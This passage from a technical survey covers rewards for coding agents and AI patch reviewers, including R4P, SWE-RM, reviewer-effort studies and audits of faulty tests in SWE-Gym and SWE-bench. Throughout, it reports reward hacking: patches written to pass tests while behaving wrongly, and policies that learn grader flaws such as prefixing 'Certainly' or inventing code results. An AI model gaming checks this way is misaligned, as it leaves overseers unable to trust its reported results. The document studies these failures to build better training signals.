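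The labels usually come from hidden tests, because a trainer can run the tests on any number of patches. But a label can be wrong when the tests miss a bug. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models tried to write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Agents that are only trying to fix the bug would probably write such patches less often.

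Merge decisions reflect more of what matters to a project, but they are hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analysed 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents, including 717 inspected by hand. About a third of the rejections (33.1%) had no visible reason, and only 35.7% were clear agent failures. Of the merged pull requests, 15.4% needed feedback or direct changes from a reviewer, so a "merged" label doesn't always mean that the agent's first version was good. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) therefore predicts acceptance and review effort separately, measuring effort by the number of comments and the time to merge.

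Later events don't settle whether a review was right either. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that merge outcomes depend on social as well as technical factors. It does not use reverts (undoing a merged change) as its main sign of trouble, because developers also revert code during a redesign.

A test-based label misses much of what reviewers write about. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20 replies a year, starting in 2015, from the mailing list for the Linux kernel's memory management. Design was the main subject of 40.0% of the replies, style and documentation of 11.8%, and bugs or security of 8.2%. Automatic tools produced 7.3%, and the other 32.7% were administrative or casual. Some of the design replies concern corner cases that a test could check, but others discuss trade-offs that no test can settle. A trainer also can't treat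 silence as approval, because 53.2% of the patches in a sample from 2024 had received no review.

### High scores without good judgement

Suppose eight of ten patches are wrong. One reviewer answers "wrong" every time. Another reads the patches, accepts both correct ones and rejects six of the eight wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
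|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "wrong" | 0 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reads the patches | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.55 |

Plain accuracy can't tell them apart. Balanced accuracy, which ExecCritic uses to score tests, can. So can Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

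Chance agreement is the accuracy a reviewer would get by giving the same mix of answers at random. For the first reviewer it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, so kappa is 0. The second answers "wrong" six times out of ten, so its chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55.

Both measures need a set of verdicts, while the simple reward scores one verdict at a time. A designer could instead set the reward at 2.5 for accepting a correct patch and 0.625 for rejecting a wrong one, so that giving the same answer every time yields an average reward of 0.5. This may have no effect under GRPO. All the rollouts in a group judge the same patch, so the reward for a right verdict is the same for each of them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its size. Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong patches works with or without this division.

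Balancing doesn't remove lucky guesses, because a random guess on one patch is still right half the time. If eight rollouts guess and four are right, GRPO reinforces every token of those four, including reasoning that had nothing to do with the patch. Over many patches the effects of these guesses partly cancel, but the guesses still add a lot of noise.

Luck matters less if the reviewer has to judge several patches at once. Suppose one reviewer guesses and another is careful and right 90% of the time. On a single patch, the guesser scores at least as well in 55% of cases. If both judge four patches and their errors are independent, this falls to 17%.

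### R4P

In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe R4P, a reviewer that judges patches in groups of four. They built it to reward agents on issues without usable tests. In their survey of Python projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, only 28.11% of otherwise suitable pull requests came with tests.

R4P reads the issue and four candidate patches. It has no access to the tests, the reference fix or the agents' working steps, and it doesn't run code. It writes out its reasoning and then lists the patches it classifies as correct.

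reward = patches judged correctly / patches in the group

In one case from Django, the code that loads middleware (components that process web requests) changed a variable called `handler` and kept the change even when it then skipped the component. Patches 2 and 3 fixed this with a temporary variable, and patches 1 and 4 were wrong. R4P accepted patches 2, 3 and 4, so it judged three of the four correctly, which would earn 0.75 in training. An answer in the wrong format earns 0. During training, R4P wrote 16 answers for each set of four patches, and GRPO compared their rewards.

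Seeing the patches together also helps the reviewer understand each one. If two patches change the same line differently, the difference points the reviewer to the detail that matters. If they change different places, each one shows the reviewer code that the others leave out. Models that judged patches one at a time accepted too many wrong ones, and reinforcement learning on single patches was unstable.

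To get training data, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write six patches for each of 2,438 issues and labelled the patches by running tests. Only about 30% passed, so a policy could have earned an average reward of about 0.7 by judging every patch to be wrong. They formed groups of four from each set of six and chose 7,599 groups in which correct and wrong patches were more evenly mixed.

They evaluated R4P on 1,340 patches from four other agent set-ups, about half of them correct:

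| Reviewer | Patches judged correctly | Groups judged entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, R4P's starting point | 61.9% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6% | 30.4% |
| R4P | 72.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 41.5% |

The starting model scored 55.9% when it judged each patch alone, so grouping added six points and training another ten. With equal numbers of correct and wrong patches, chance agreement is 0.5, so R4P's accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.44. The figures in the last column may be too high, because the formula printed in the paper checks only whether R4P accepted the right number of patches in a group.

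Xu and colleagues then used R4P as the only source of reward for a simple agent, Mini-SE, which can search and edit code but not run it. A patch earned 1 if R4P accepted it and 0 otherwise. Mini-SE reached 26.2% on SWE-bench Verified, ten points more than the untrained Qwen3-32B model. When it wrote 16 patches per issue and R4P chose one, it reached 32.8%. A reviewer that misjudges more than a quarter of patches can therefore still train an agent. It is unclear how much those mistakes lowered Mini-SE's score, because Xu and colleagues didn't train the same agent on test results, although the training issues had tests. R4P is much faster than running the tests, taking at most a second per issue compared with an average of 50 seconds.

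R4P's accuracy also depends on which patches it is given together. Accuracy was close to 90% when the four patches were very similar or very different, and lower in between. R4P was less accurate on short patches, so Xu and colleagues suggest giving no reward for extremely short ones. Like other reward models, it may also become less reliable as the agent changes, so Xu and colleagues propose recalibrating it periodically against real test results.

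### SWE-RM

A reviewer can also give a score instead of a verdict. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to read the complete record of an agent's attempt and answer YES if the attempt resolved the issue or NO if it didn't. The score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

SWE-RM learned by imitation from labels based on fail-to-pass tests. R4P also learned from test results, but by reinforcement learning. SWE-RM runs no tests when it scores an attempt, though the record of the attempt may include the output of tests that the agent ran. A model that reads up to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of these long records, so Shum and colleagues extended the limit to 256,000, which was enough for all of them. R4P needs much less text and can judge patches from any agent, but it can't use the extra evidence in these records.

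A reviewer that is good at picking the best attempt may still be a bad source of reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a reviewer that were almost equally good at choosing among attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Using one as the reward improved the agent steadily, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Four attempts include one correct one, and two reviewers score them:

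| | Correct attempt | Wrong attempt 1 | Wrong attempt 2 | Wrong attempt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Reviewer B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

Both reviewers pick the correct attempt. But when reviewer B's output is used as the reward, the first two wrong attempts get an advantage of +0.15, so the update reinforces them.

Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measures. One is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, on which their two versions differed by 0.095. The other is calibration, or how closely scores match actual success rates. If calibration is good, about 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 are correct. The mix of labels in the training data strongly affected calibration. On one agent's attempts, the average gap between scores and actual success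 rates was 0.080 when the training data had two correct attempts for every wrong one, and 0.349 when it had eight wrong attempts for every correct one. The success rate after selection differed by less than two points, so a designer who measured only that would hardly notice the problem.

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues add the score to the test result:

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
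| Resolves the issue | 1 + score |
| Finished, but doesn't resolve it | score |
| Unfinished | −0.5 + score |

Because the score lies between 0 and 1, a finished attempt that fails can't earn a higher reward than one that passes. The score does separate attempts that all pass or all fail, which would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. Training with this combined reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone, a difference of about 15 tasks. Training on the score alone progressed faster at first but did less well later.

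*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. The policy itself compares attempts that had the same test result, and its preferences add only a limited bonus. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also calls its reward execution-free, but that reward measures similarity to the reference fix.

### Claude 5.5 reviewers on wrong patches that pass the tests

Review is most useful for wrong patches that the existing tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how well three Claude 5.5 models catch them. The study used 90 agent-written patches for Django issues, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. SWE-ABS, a stronger set of tests, rejected 60 of them and accepted 30.

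Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewers could read the repository, run commands and write their own tests, but had no internet access and couldn't see the grading tests or the reference fix. Their instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Shen and colleagues preregistered the Opus part in November 2026, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main reviews began. The Sonnet and Haiku parts are exploratory.

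The table uses corrected labels, with 55 wrong and 35 correct patches. It counts 15 unusable answers as rejections.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | low | 18 (33%) | 2 (6%) | 0.635 |
| Opus | medium | 29 (53%) | 2 (6%) | 0.735 |
| Opus | high | 30 (55%) | 2 (6%) | 0.744 |
| Sonnet | low | 19 (35%) | 2 (6%) | 0.644 |
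| Sonnet | medium | 22 (40%) | 3 (9%) | 0.657 |
| Sonnet | high | 28 (51%) | 3 (9%) | 0.712 |
| Haiku | low | 12 (22%) | 2 (6%) | 0.581 |
| Haiku | medium | 20 (36%) | 7 (20%) | 0.582 |
| Haiku | high | 27 (49%) | 4 (11%) | 0.688 |

Every model caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low. Opus made almost all of its gain by medium effort, while Sonnet and Haiku still improved noticeably from medium to high. Even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches.

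Plain accuracy would be a poor reward here, because answering "wrong" every time would be right for 61% of the 90 patches, while Opus at low effort, which at least distinguishes between patches, is right for 57%. In practice, correct patches outnumber wrong ones. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of agents' Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong, so accepting everything would be right 83.3% of the time. If Opus filtered such patches at high effort, 91.2% of those it accepted would be correct.

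The labels needed correcting because some of the stronger tests were unfair. After the reviews, Shen and colleagues checked all 90 labels against seven written rules and changed 11. Eight patches labeled wrong were relabeled correct. For seven of them, the failing test checked a detail that the issue doesn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and for the eighth, the test was broken. Three patches labeled correct were relabeled wrong because they don't handle an input that the reference fix handles. These changes moved the totals from 60 wrong and 30 correct to 55 wrong and 35 correct.

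Under the original labels, Opus's balanced accuracy was 0.592, 0.658 and 0.642 at low, medium and high effort, so medium scored higher than high. The preregistered tests' outcomes did not change. Changing labels after seeing the verdicts can favour the reviewer, but Shen and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the rules first and checking every label, including those the reviewers had matched. If the original labels had been used as rewards, 11 of the 90 patches would have trained the reviewer towards the wrong answer.

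The corrected labels may still be too strict. A language model judged that the issue clearly requires the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, and doesn't require it for 32. At high effort, Opus accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32. Some of the accepted patches may therefore be acceptable solutions to the issue as written. Without those 32 patches, the data no longer establish that high effort beats low for any model.

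Memory may have influenced the verdicts too. Given only the issue text, Opus could reproduce 67% of the changed lines in the reference fixes, excluding lines that appear in the issue. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that seemed to rely on memory of the fix, compared with 46% in the others. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, or the patches in those reviews may have been harder to judge.

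### Rewards for written comments

A verdict doesn't tell the patch's author what to change. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, trained a model to write review comments with a system called CoRAL. Their 176,616 examples each contain the submitted code, a human comment and the code as revised in response. They first trained CodeLlama-7B to imitate the comments, then applied PPO with one of three rewards:

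- **Similarity of meaning:** how close the comment is to the human one, according to a model that represents sentences as vectors.
- **Predictability of the revision:** how well a second model, given the comment, predicts the human's revised code.
- **Success of the edit:** how closely the second model's own edit, made by following the comment, matches the human's revised code.

In one example, a human reviewer asks the author to move a declaration out of a loop. A generated comment that suggests initialising the variable before the loop makes the same point in different words, so it should score well on similarity of meaning. A comment that only calls the code too complex may be true, but it gives the second model little information about what to change, so it should receive a lower edit-based reward.

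| Training | Median BLEU (word overlap with the human comment, from 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.05 |
| Predictability of the revision | 7.31 |
| Similarity of meaning | 7.68 |
| Success of the edit | 8.67 |

BLEU penalizes rewording, so it is a weak measure of usefulness. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also had another language model, o3-mini, compare 1,000 pairs of comments. It chose the comment from the model trained on successful edits in 70% of cases and the one from the model trained only by imitation in 25%. A person judged 100 of the pairs and agreed with o3-mini on 76, with a kappa of 0.62.

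The edit-based reward treats the human's revision as the only right outcome. A comment about a serious fault that the human missed would lead to a different edit and so receive a lower reward. A comment that dictates the replacement code could receive a high reward without explaining anything. There is also little room for improvement, since the edits scored 0.77 before reinforcement learning and 0.84 after. The starting score is probably high because a revision leaves most of the code unchanged.

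Lin and colleagues compare faults instead of wording or edits. In their evaluation, a language model reads a reviewer's list of problems alongside the patch that later fixed the bug, and judges how much of the actual fault the list covers. A trainer could use this score as a reward but would have to penalize false reports, because otherwise the policy could raise its coverage by listing every possible problem.

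### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

When the reward depends only on the verdict, a reviewer can earn it with mistaken reasoning. In the Django example, patch 1 is wrong because it creates the middleware component before preparing the `handler` that the component needs. R4P rejected the patch, but it got the order of these steps backwards and objected to a missing `else` block instead. The rejection still counts towards the reward, so GRPO would reinforce the misreading along with the verdict.

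Shen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used language models to compare each review of a wrong patch with the defect its label was based on. Of the 205 reviews that rejected the patch, 146 named that defect, 23 named part of it and 36 named something else. A reward for agreeing with the label would be the same for all 205, though some of the 36 may have found another real defect.

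Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect. The reviewer may have thought the issue didn't require fixing it. The reward gives these reviews 0, the same as reviews that missed the defect.

One remedy is to reward a rejection only if the reviewer locates the fault. This is easy with mutants, since the changed line is known. With an agent's own wrong patch, somebody first has to work out what is wrong, and the fault may be a missing case with no line to point to. The grader then needs a second model to decide whether the reviewer's description matches the fault, and that model can make mistakes or accept a vague description that fits many faults.

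Another remedy is to require a counterexample that the grader can run. The reviewer submits a test along with the verdict "wrong", and earns the reward only if the test fails on the patch and passes on the reference fix. This is the fail-to-pass check with the patch in place of the buggy program. For the page-counting patch `total // size`, at ten items per page unless stated otherwise, three reasons for rejection would fare as follows:

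| Reason given | Result with the patch | Result with the reference fix | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 items need three pages | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 items need three pages | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A page size of 0 must not cause a crash | crash | crash | 0 |

A reward for the verdict alone would pay 1 for all three.

Reviewers with tools can often supply such evidence. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 216 of the 232 rejecting reviews gave a specific input and its output, or a command and its result. Running this evidence on the reference fix would also expose many false alarms. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the reference fix shares, so a test for that defect would fail on both versions. Running the test on the reference fix matters even when a capable model writes it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found that 61.9% of model-written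 tests meant to block wrong patches also failed on the reference fix.

Like any generated test, a counterexample can still be too strict, so a trainer would also need a penalty for rejecting correct work, such as the one Mohsin and colleagues use.

Requiring proof only for rejections can also make the reviewer too lenient. Suppose it is 60% sure that a patch is wrong, and its counterexample would work half the time if the patch is wrong. Rejecting then earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average, while accepting earns 0.4, so the reward favours accepting a patch that is probably wrong. Giving 0.5 for a correct rejection without a working counterexample raises the average for rejecting to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is more than accepting earns, but it also partly rewards lucky guesses again. Neither version helps with poor design or readability, because no input makes a badly organised but working patch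 fail.

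## What wrong labels and weak hidden tests do to training

The labels that train a reviewer usually come from hidden tests, which also supply other rewards. If the tests wrongly pass or fail an honest attempt, the error can enter training in several places.

Suppose that the three hidden tests for the page-counting bug all use ten items per page, as the issue does. An agent takes ten to be the fixed page size and writes `(total + 9) // size`. This gives the right answers for 20, 21 and 5 items, so the patch passes. But for 41 items at 20 per page it returns two pages instead of three. This is a false acceptance, meaning that the tests pass a wrong patch, and it distorts three rewards:

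- The agent that wrote the patch earns a full-task reward of 1.
- A reviewer that notices the fixed 9 and rejects the patch earns 0, because the stored label is "correct".
- ExecCritic scores generated tests on labelled patches, so a test that includes the 41-item case loses credit for rejecting a "correct" one. If this is one of four patches labelled correct and the test makes no other mistake, its balanced accuracy is 0.875 and its reward drops from 1.0 to 0.5. A test without the 41-item case keeps the full 1.0.

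The opposite error is a false rejection, where the tests fail a correct patch, usually over a detail the issue doesn't specify. Mutation scores mostly avoid both errors because they depend on the reference program instead of the hidden tests.

### Correct patches that the tests reject

People who build collections of training tasks normally include a task after checking that its tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. This check shows that an agent can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix will earn it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for correct fixes that were rejected by the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub tasks for training coding agents.

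Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compared every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. If either model flagged an assertion that might reject a correct patch, each wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. An assertion counted as faulty only if it rejected such a patch and the model that wrote the patch judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's patches and debated the case.

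Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had at least one faulty assertion. In about half of these, a test required behaviour that the issue doesn't specify. In one task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue reports that removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error. The hidden test also requires the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which the issue doesn't mention. The untrained model failed all eight attempts at the task. When Zhang and colleagues added the message to the issue, it succeeded in seven.

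Running the tests proves that they reject a patch, but models still judge whether the patch is reasonable. Two researchers checked 45 suspect assertions without seeing the models' verdicts, and for 33 of them, both agreed that the issue and repository leave the detail open. The true rate may therefore be somewhat below 55%. Some cases have no clear answer. In one, the issue describes a fault in arrays but illustrates its cause with an integer, and the models disagreed about whether a test could fairly require integers to work.

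OpenAI found similar faults in two collections used for evaluation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on a particular implementation | 35.5% | A test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
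| Tests check functions that the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | A SymPy change fixed three issues, and the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents confirmed 200 of them, and a separate review with five engineers per task confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, including those whose tests are too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted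 review did so in 4.1%.

### Wrong patches that the tests accept

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* first appeared in June 2026. A later version adds a check of real training data, 5,016 recorded attempts used to train the open coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B by imitation. The agent's developers had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. For 873 patches whose text differs from the reference fix, the audit ran both the patch and the fix on inputs chosen by a model.

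Of the 873 patches, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes. A difference can be harmless, such as a change in ordering or formatting, so 19.4% is an upper bound on the share of wrong fixes that this comparison can show. A model reviewed the 169 patches and judged 60 of them wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of these and judged another 32 wrong. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one model's judgment is enough. No person labelled any of the cases.

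The same method gave 5.4% for patches from R2E-Gym, a second training collection. One of those patches set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the developer had turned that option off. In a sample from a third collection, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the audit judged 2.3% of rewarded patches wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report a much higher rate. They counted as wrong 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches that an untrained model with 9 billion parameters wrote for audited SWE-Gym tasks. A patch counted as wrong only if both models classified it as incorrect and a script showed that it had broken something, by giving the same result on the old code and the reference fix but a different one on the patch. Another 37.3% remained undetermined.

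The rates differ partly because Zhang and colleagues include any damage to existing behaviour, even in code that the issue doesn't mention, while the other audit reviewed only differences on cases from the issue. The 26.1% may also include some acceptable patches. Of the two researchers who checked a sample of 15, one judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12.

### How random errors shrink the signal

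If the tests accept a correct patch with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, the expected rewards are a and b, so the gap between them is a − b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that a perfect check would give.

Under GRPO, this gap scales the whole update. The table shows the expected values for a group of four rollouts, one correct and three wrong:

| | Perfect check | a = 0.9, b = 0.2 |
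|---|---|---|
| Reward for the correct patch | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward for each wrong patch | 0 | 0.2 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Advantage of the correct patch | +0.75 | +0.525 |
| Advantage of each wrong patch | −0.25 | −0.175 |

Both advantages are 70% of their usual size and keep their signs. The same holds for any mix of correct and wrong patches:

expected advantage = (a − b) × advantage under a perfect check

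Dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the signal a little more. In a large group where a quarter of the patches are correct, the errors raise the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.43 to 0.48, so the advantages fall to about 63% of their usual size.

On hard tasks, most of the rewarded attempts can be wrong even though the average update still points in the right direction. Suppose the policy solves a task 2% of the time, and the tests pass 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. Correct patches that pass then make up 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of all attempts, and wrong patches that pass make up 0.98 × 0.2 = 19.6%, so more than nine in ten rewarded attempts are wrong. Learning from such a task relies on the errors averaging out over many attempts.

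*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same gap from a mathematical model of training. The paper predicts that the policy learns if a is greater than b, drifts if they are equal, and gets worse if b is greater. In its experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the boundary between learning and getting worse was also at a gap of zero.

The type of error can matter even when the gap is the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, compares two of these experiments with a gap of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

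### Errors that the policy can learn

The derivation assumes that errors strike at random, so that every wrong patch has the same chance of passing. Real tests tend to make the same mistake each time. Suppose that 25% of attempts are correct and pass with probability 0.9 as before, and 15% wrongly assume ten items per page and always pass. The other 60% are wrong in other ways and always fail. On average, the tests still accept one wrong patch in five, but the advantages are now quite different:

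| Type of patch | Share of attempts | Expected reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 0.9 | +0.525 |
| Wrong, assumes ten per page | 15% | 1 | +0.625 |
| Wrong in another way | 60% | 0 | −0.375 |

The update reinforces the wrong assumption more strongly than the correct solution. As the policy makes this mistake more often, b rises, reaching 1 if every wrong patch contains the mistake. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low by the end of training.

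When a hidden test consistently rejects correct patches for the same unfair reason, the policy learns to satisfy the unfair requirement. One SWE-Gym task is to make the data library pandas warn users about an outdated way of reading data. The issue doesn't give the warning's text, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact words. In one group of eight attempts during training, every patch added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence earned a reward of 1, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. The mean reward was 0.25, so these four received an advantage of −0.25 and the two matching patches received +0.75.

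Such a test also favours a model that remembers the project's later code. In a Django task, the hidden tests use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes while solving the task.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted repeatable errors in a check for sums of decimal numbers. With correct rewards, their models improved from about 20% to 90%. Random errors at moderate rates slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Repeatable false rejections had a similar effect. When the check rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at the sums. A model can't get around a check that rejects every answer on some subject, because the policy then has nothing to learn from on that subject.

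False acceptances did more damage. In one experiment, the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start its answers with the word but usually still worked through the problem, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the result. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the rewards were correct.

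The outcome depended largely on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. The initial error rate was a poor predictor. Egashira and colleagues compared a check that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it ended worse, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

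### Experiments on code

Errors in software tests may be harder to exploit than the arithmetic errors, which were artificial and easy to find. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. They rewarded the model for the share of unit tests its code passed, and reversed some of the test results at random.

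Reversing all the results in a group together caused an average loss of less than one point when it affected up to 20% of groups, and two points at 30%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger. Reversing the results of individual rollouts did more harm. With an error rate of 10%, the final reward was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group errors and 0.884 for correct rewards. One likely reason is that reversing a single reward in a group of equal rewards creates a difference unrelated to the patches, whereas reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the policy still doesn't change.

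Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass each one. The best reward during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 for real tests. These were single runs. The two judges also differ in both how many errors they make and what kind, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

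*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied naturally occurring errors by comparing training on MBPP's original tests with training on the stronger MBPP+ tests. All the trained models were scored on MBPP+. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. The share of rewarded programs counted as wrong didn't grow over 800 training steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. On inspection, only about half of the programs counted as wrong really were.

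Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that how often a grading error occurs matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce it. The results above fit this explanation, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The survey, published in October 2026, found no training experiments on how errors in grading coding agents affect learning.

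### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues supplied such an experiment a month later. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets match in difficulty. The table gives the average share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) and on the revised version of SWE-bench Pro:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
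|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without tasks that the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks raised the scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original tasks. The benefit appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the models trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% after 80, while those trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%.

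The gains from individual runs on the two sets overlap on each benchmark, but when the benchmarks are averaged, every audited run gained more than every original run. The sets also differ in more than their labels, because Zhang and colleagues had to replace the tasks they removed. Only 42 of the audited tasks have a rewritten issue, so the result is mainly evidence for removing bad tasks.

Dropping tasks that the model never solves is a common and much simpler way to clean training data, but it misses most of the faulty tasks that affect the policy. The audit had removed 74% of the never-solved tasks in the original set for false rejections, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. However, GRPO doesn't change the policy when every attempt fails. The faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups that produced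 an update. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups that produced an update, and the filter keeps all of these tasks.

When a task in the never-solved category does produce an update, it can reinforce the wrong behavior. Another Moto issue is a request to split long lists of accounts into pages, but a hidden test also checks for pages in a second kind of list. Of 40 training attempts, 30 failed only that test. The single rewarded attempt was the only one that made a change not requested in the issue.

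The extra tests made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence that false acceptances are harmless, because the tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. The benchmarks' own tests can also accept wrong patches, so the scores can't show whether the model writes fewer wrong patches. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a gain from stronger tests on a much larger set of tasks, though in single runs.

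Models can still learn from data with faulty labels. *Arctic-SWE* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original, unrepaired issues and tests. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%.

### Repairs and their costs

**Clearer task statements** can fix a false rejection without changing the test. Zhang and colleagues had a model add the missing requirement to the issue, then checked that the addition didn't give away the solution and audited the task again. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded. The untrained model then solved the repaired tasks about two more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. The repair can still make a task easier than intended. For example, one added sentence had to name the function where the fix belongs because the test calls that function directly.

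**Removing bad tasks** deals with those that nobody can repair, but it leaves a smaller collection. SWE-Gym shrank from 2,265 usable tasks to 1,087, including 184 with repaired statements. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, or roughly $3,000 in total. A cheaper version might be enough, since the two models' ratings, made without running anything, matched the final verdict on 91% and 95% of tasks. Nobody has trained a model on tasks selected this way.

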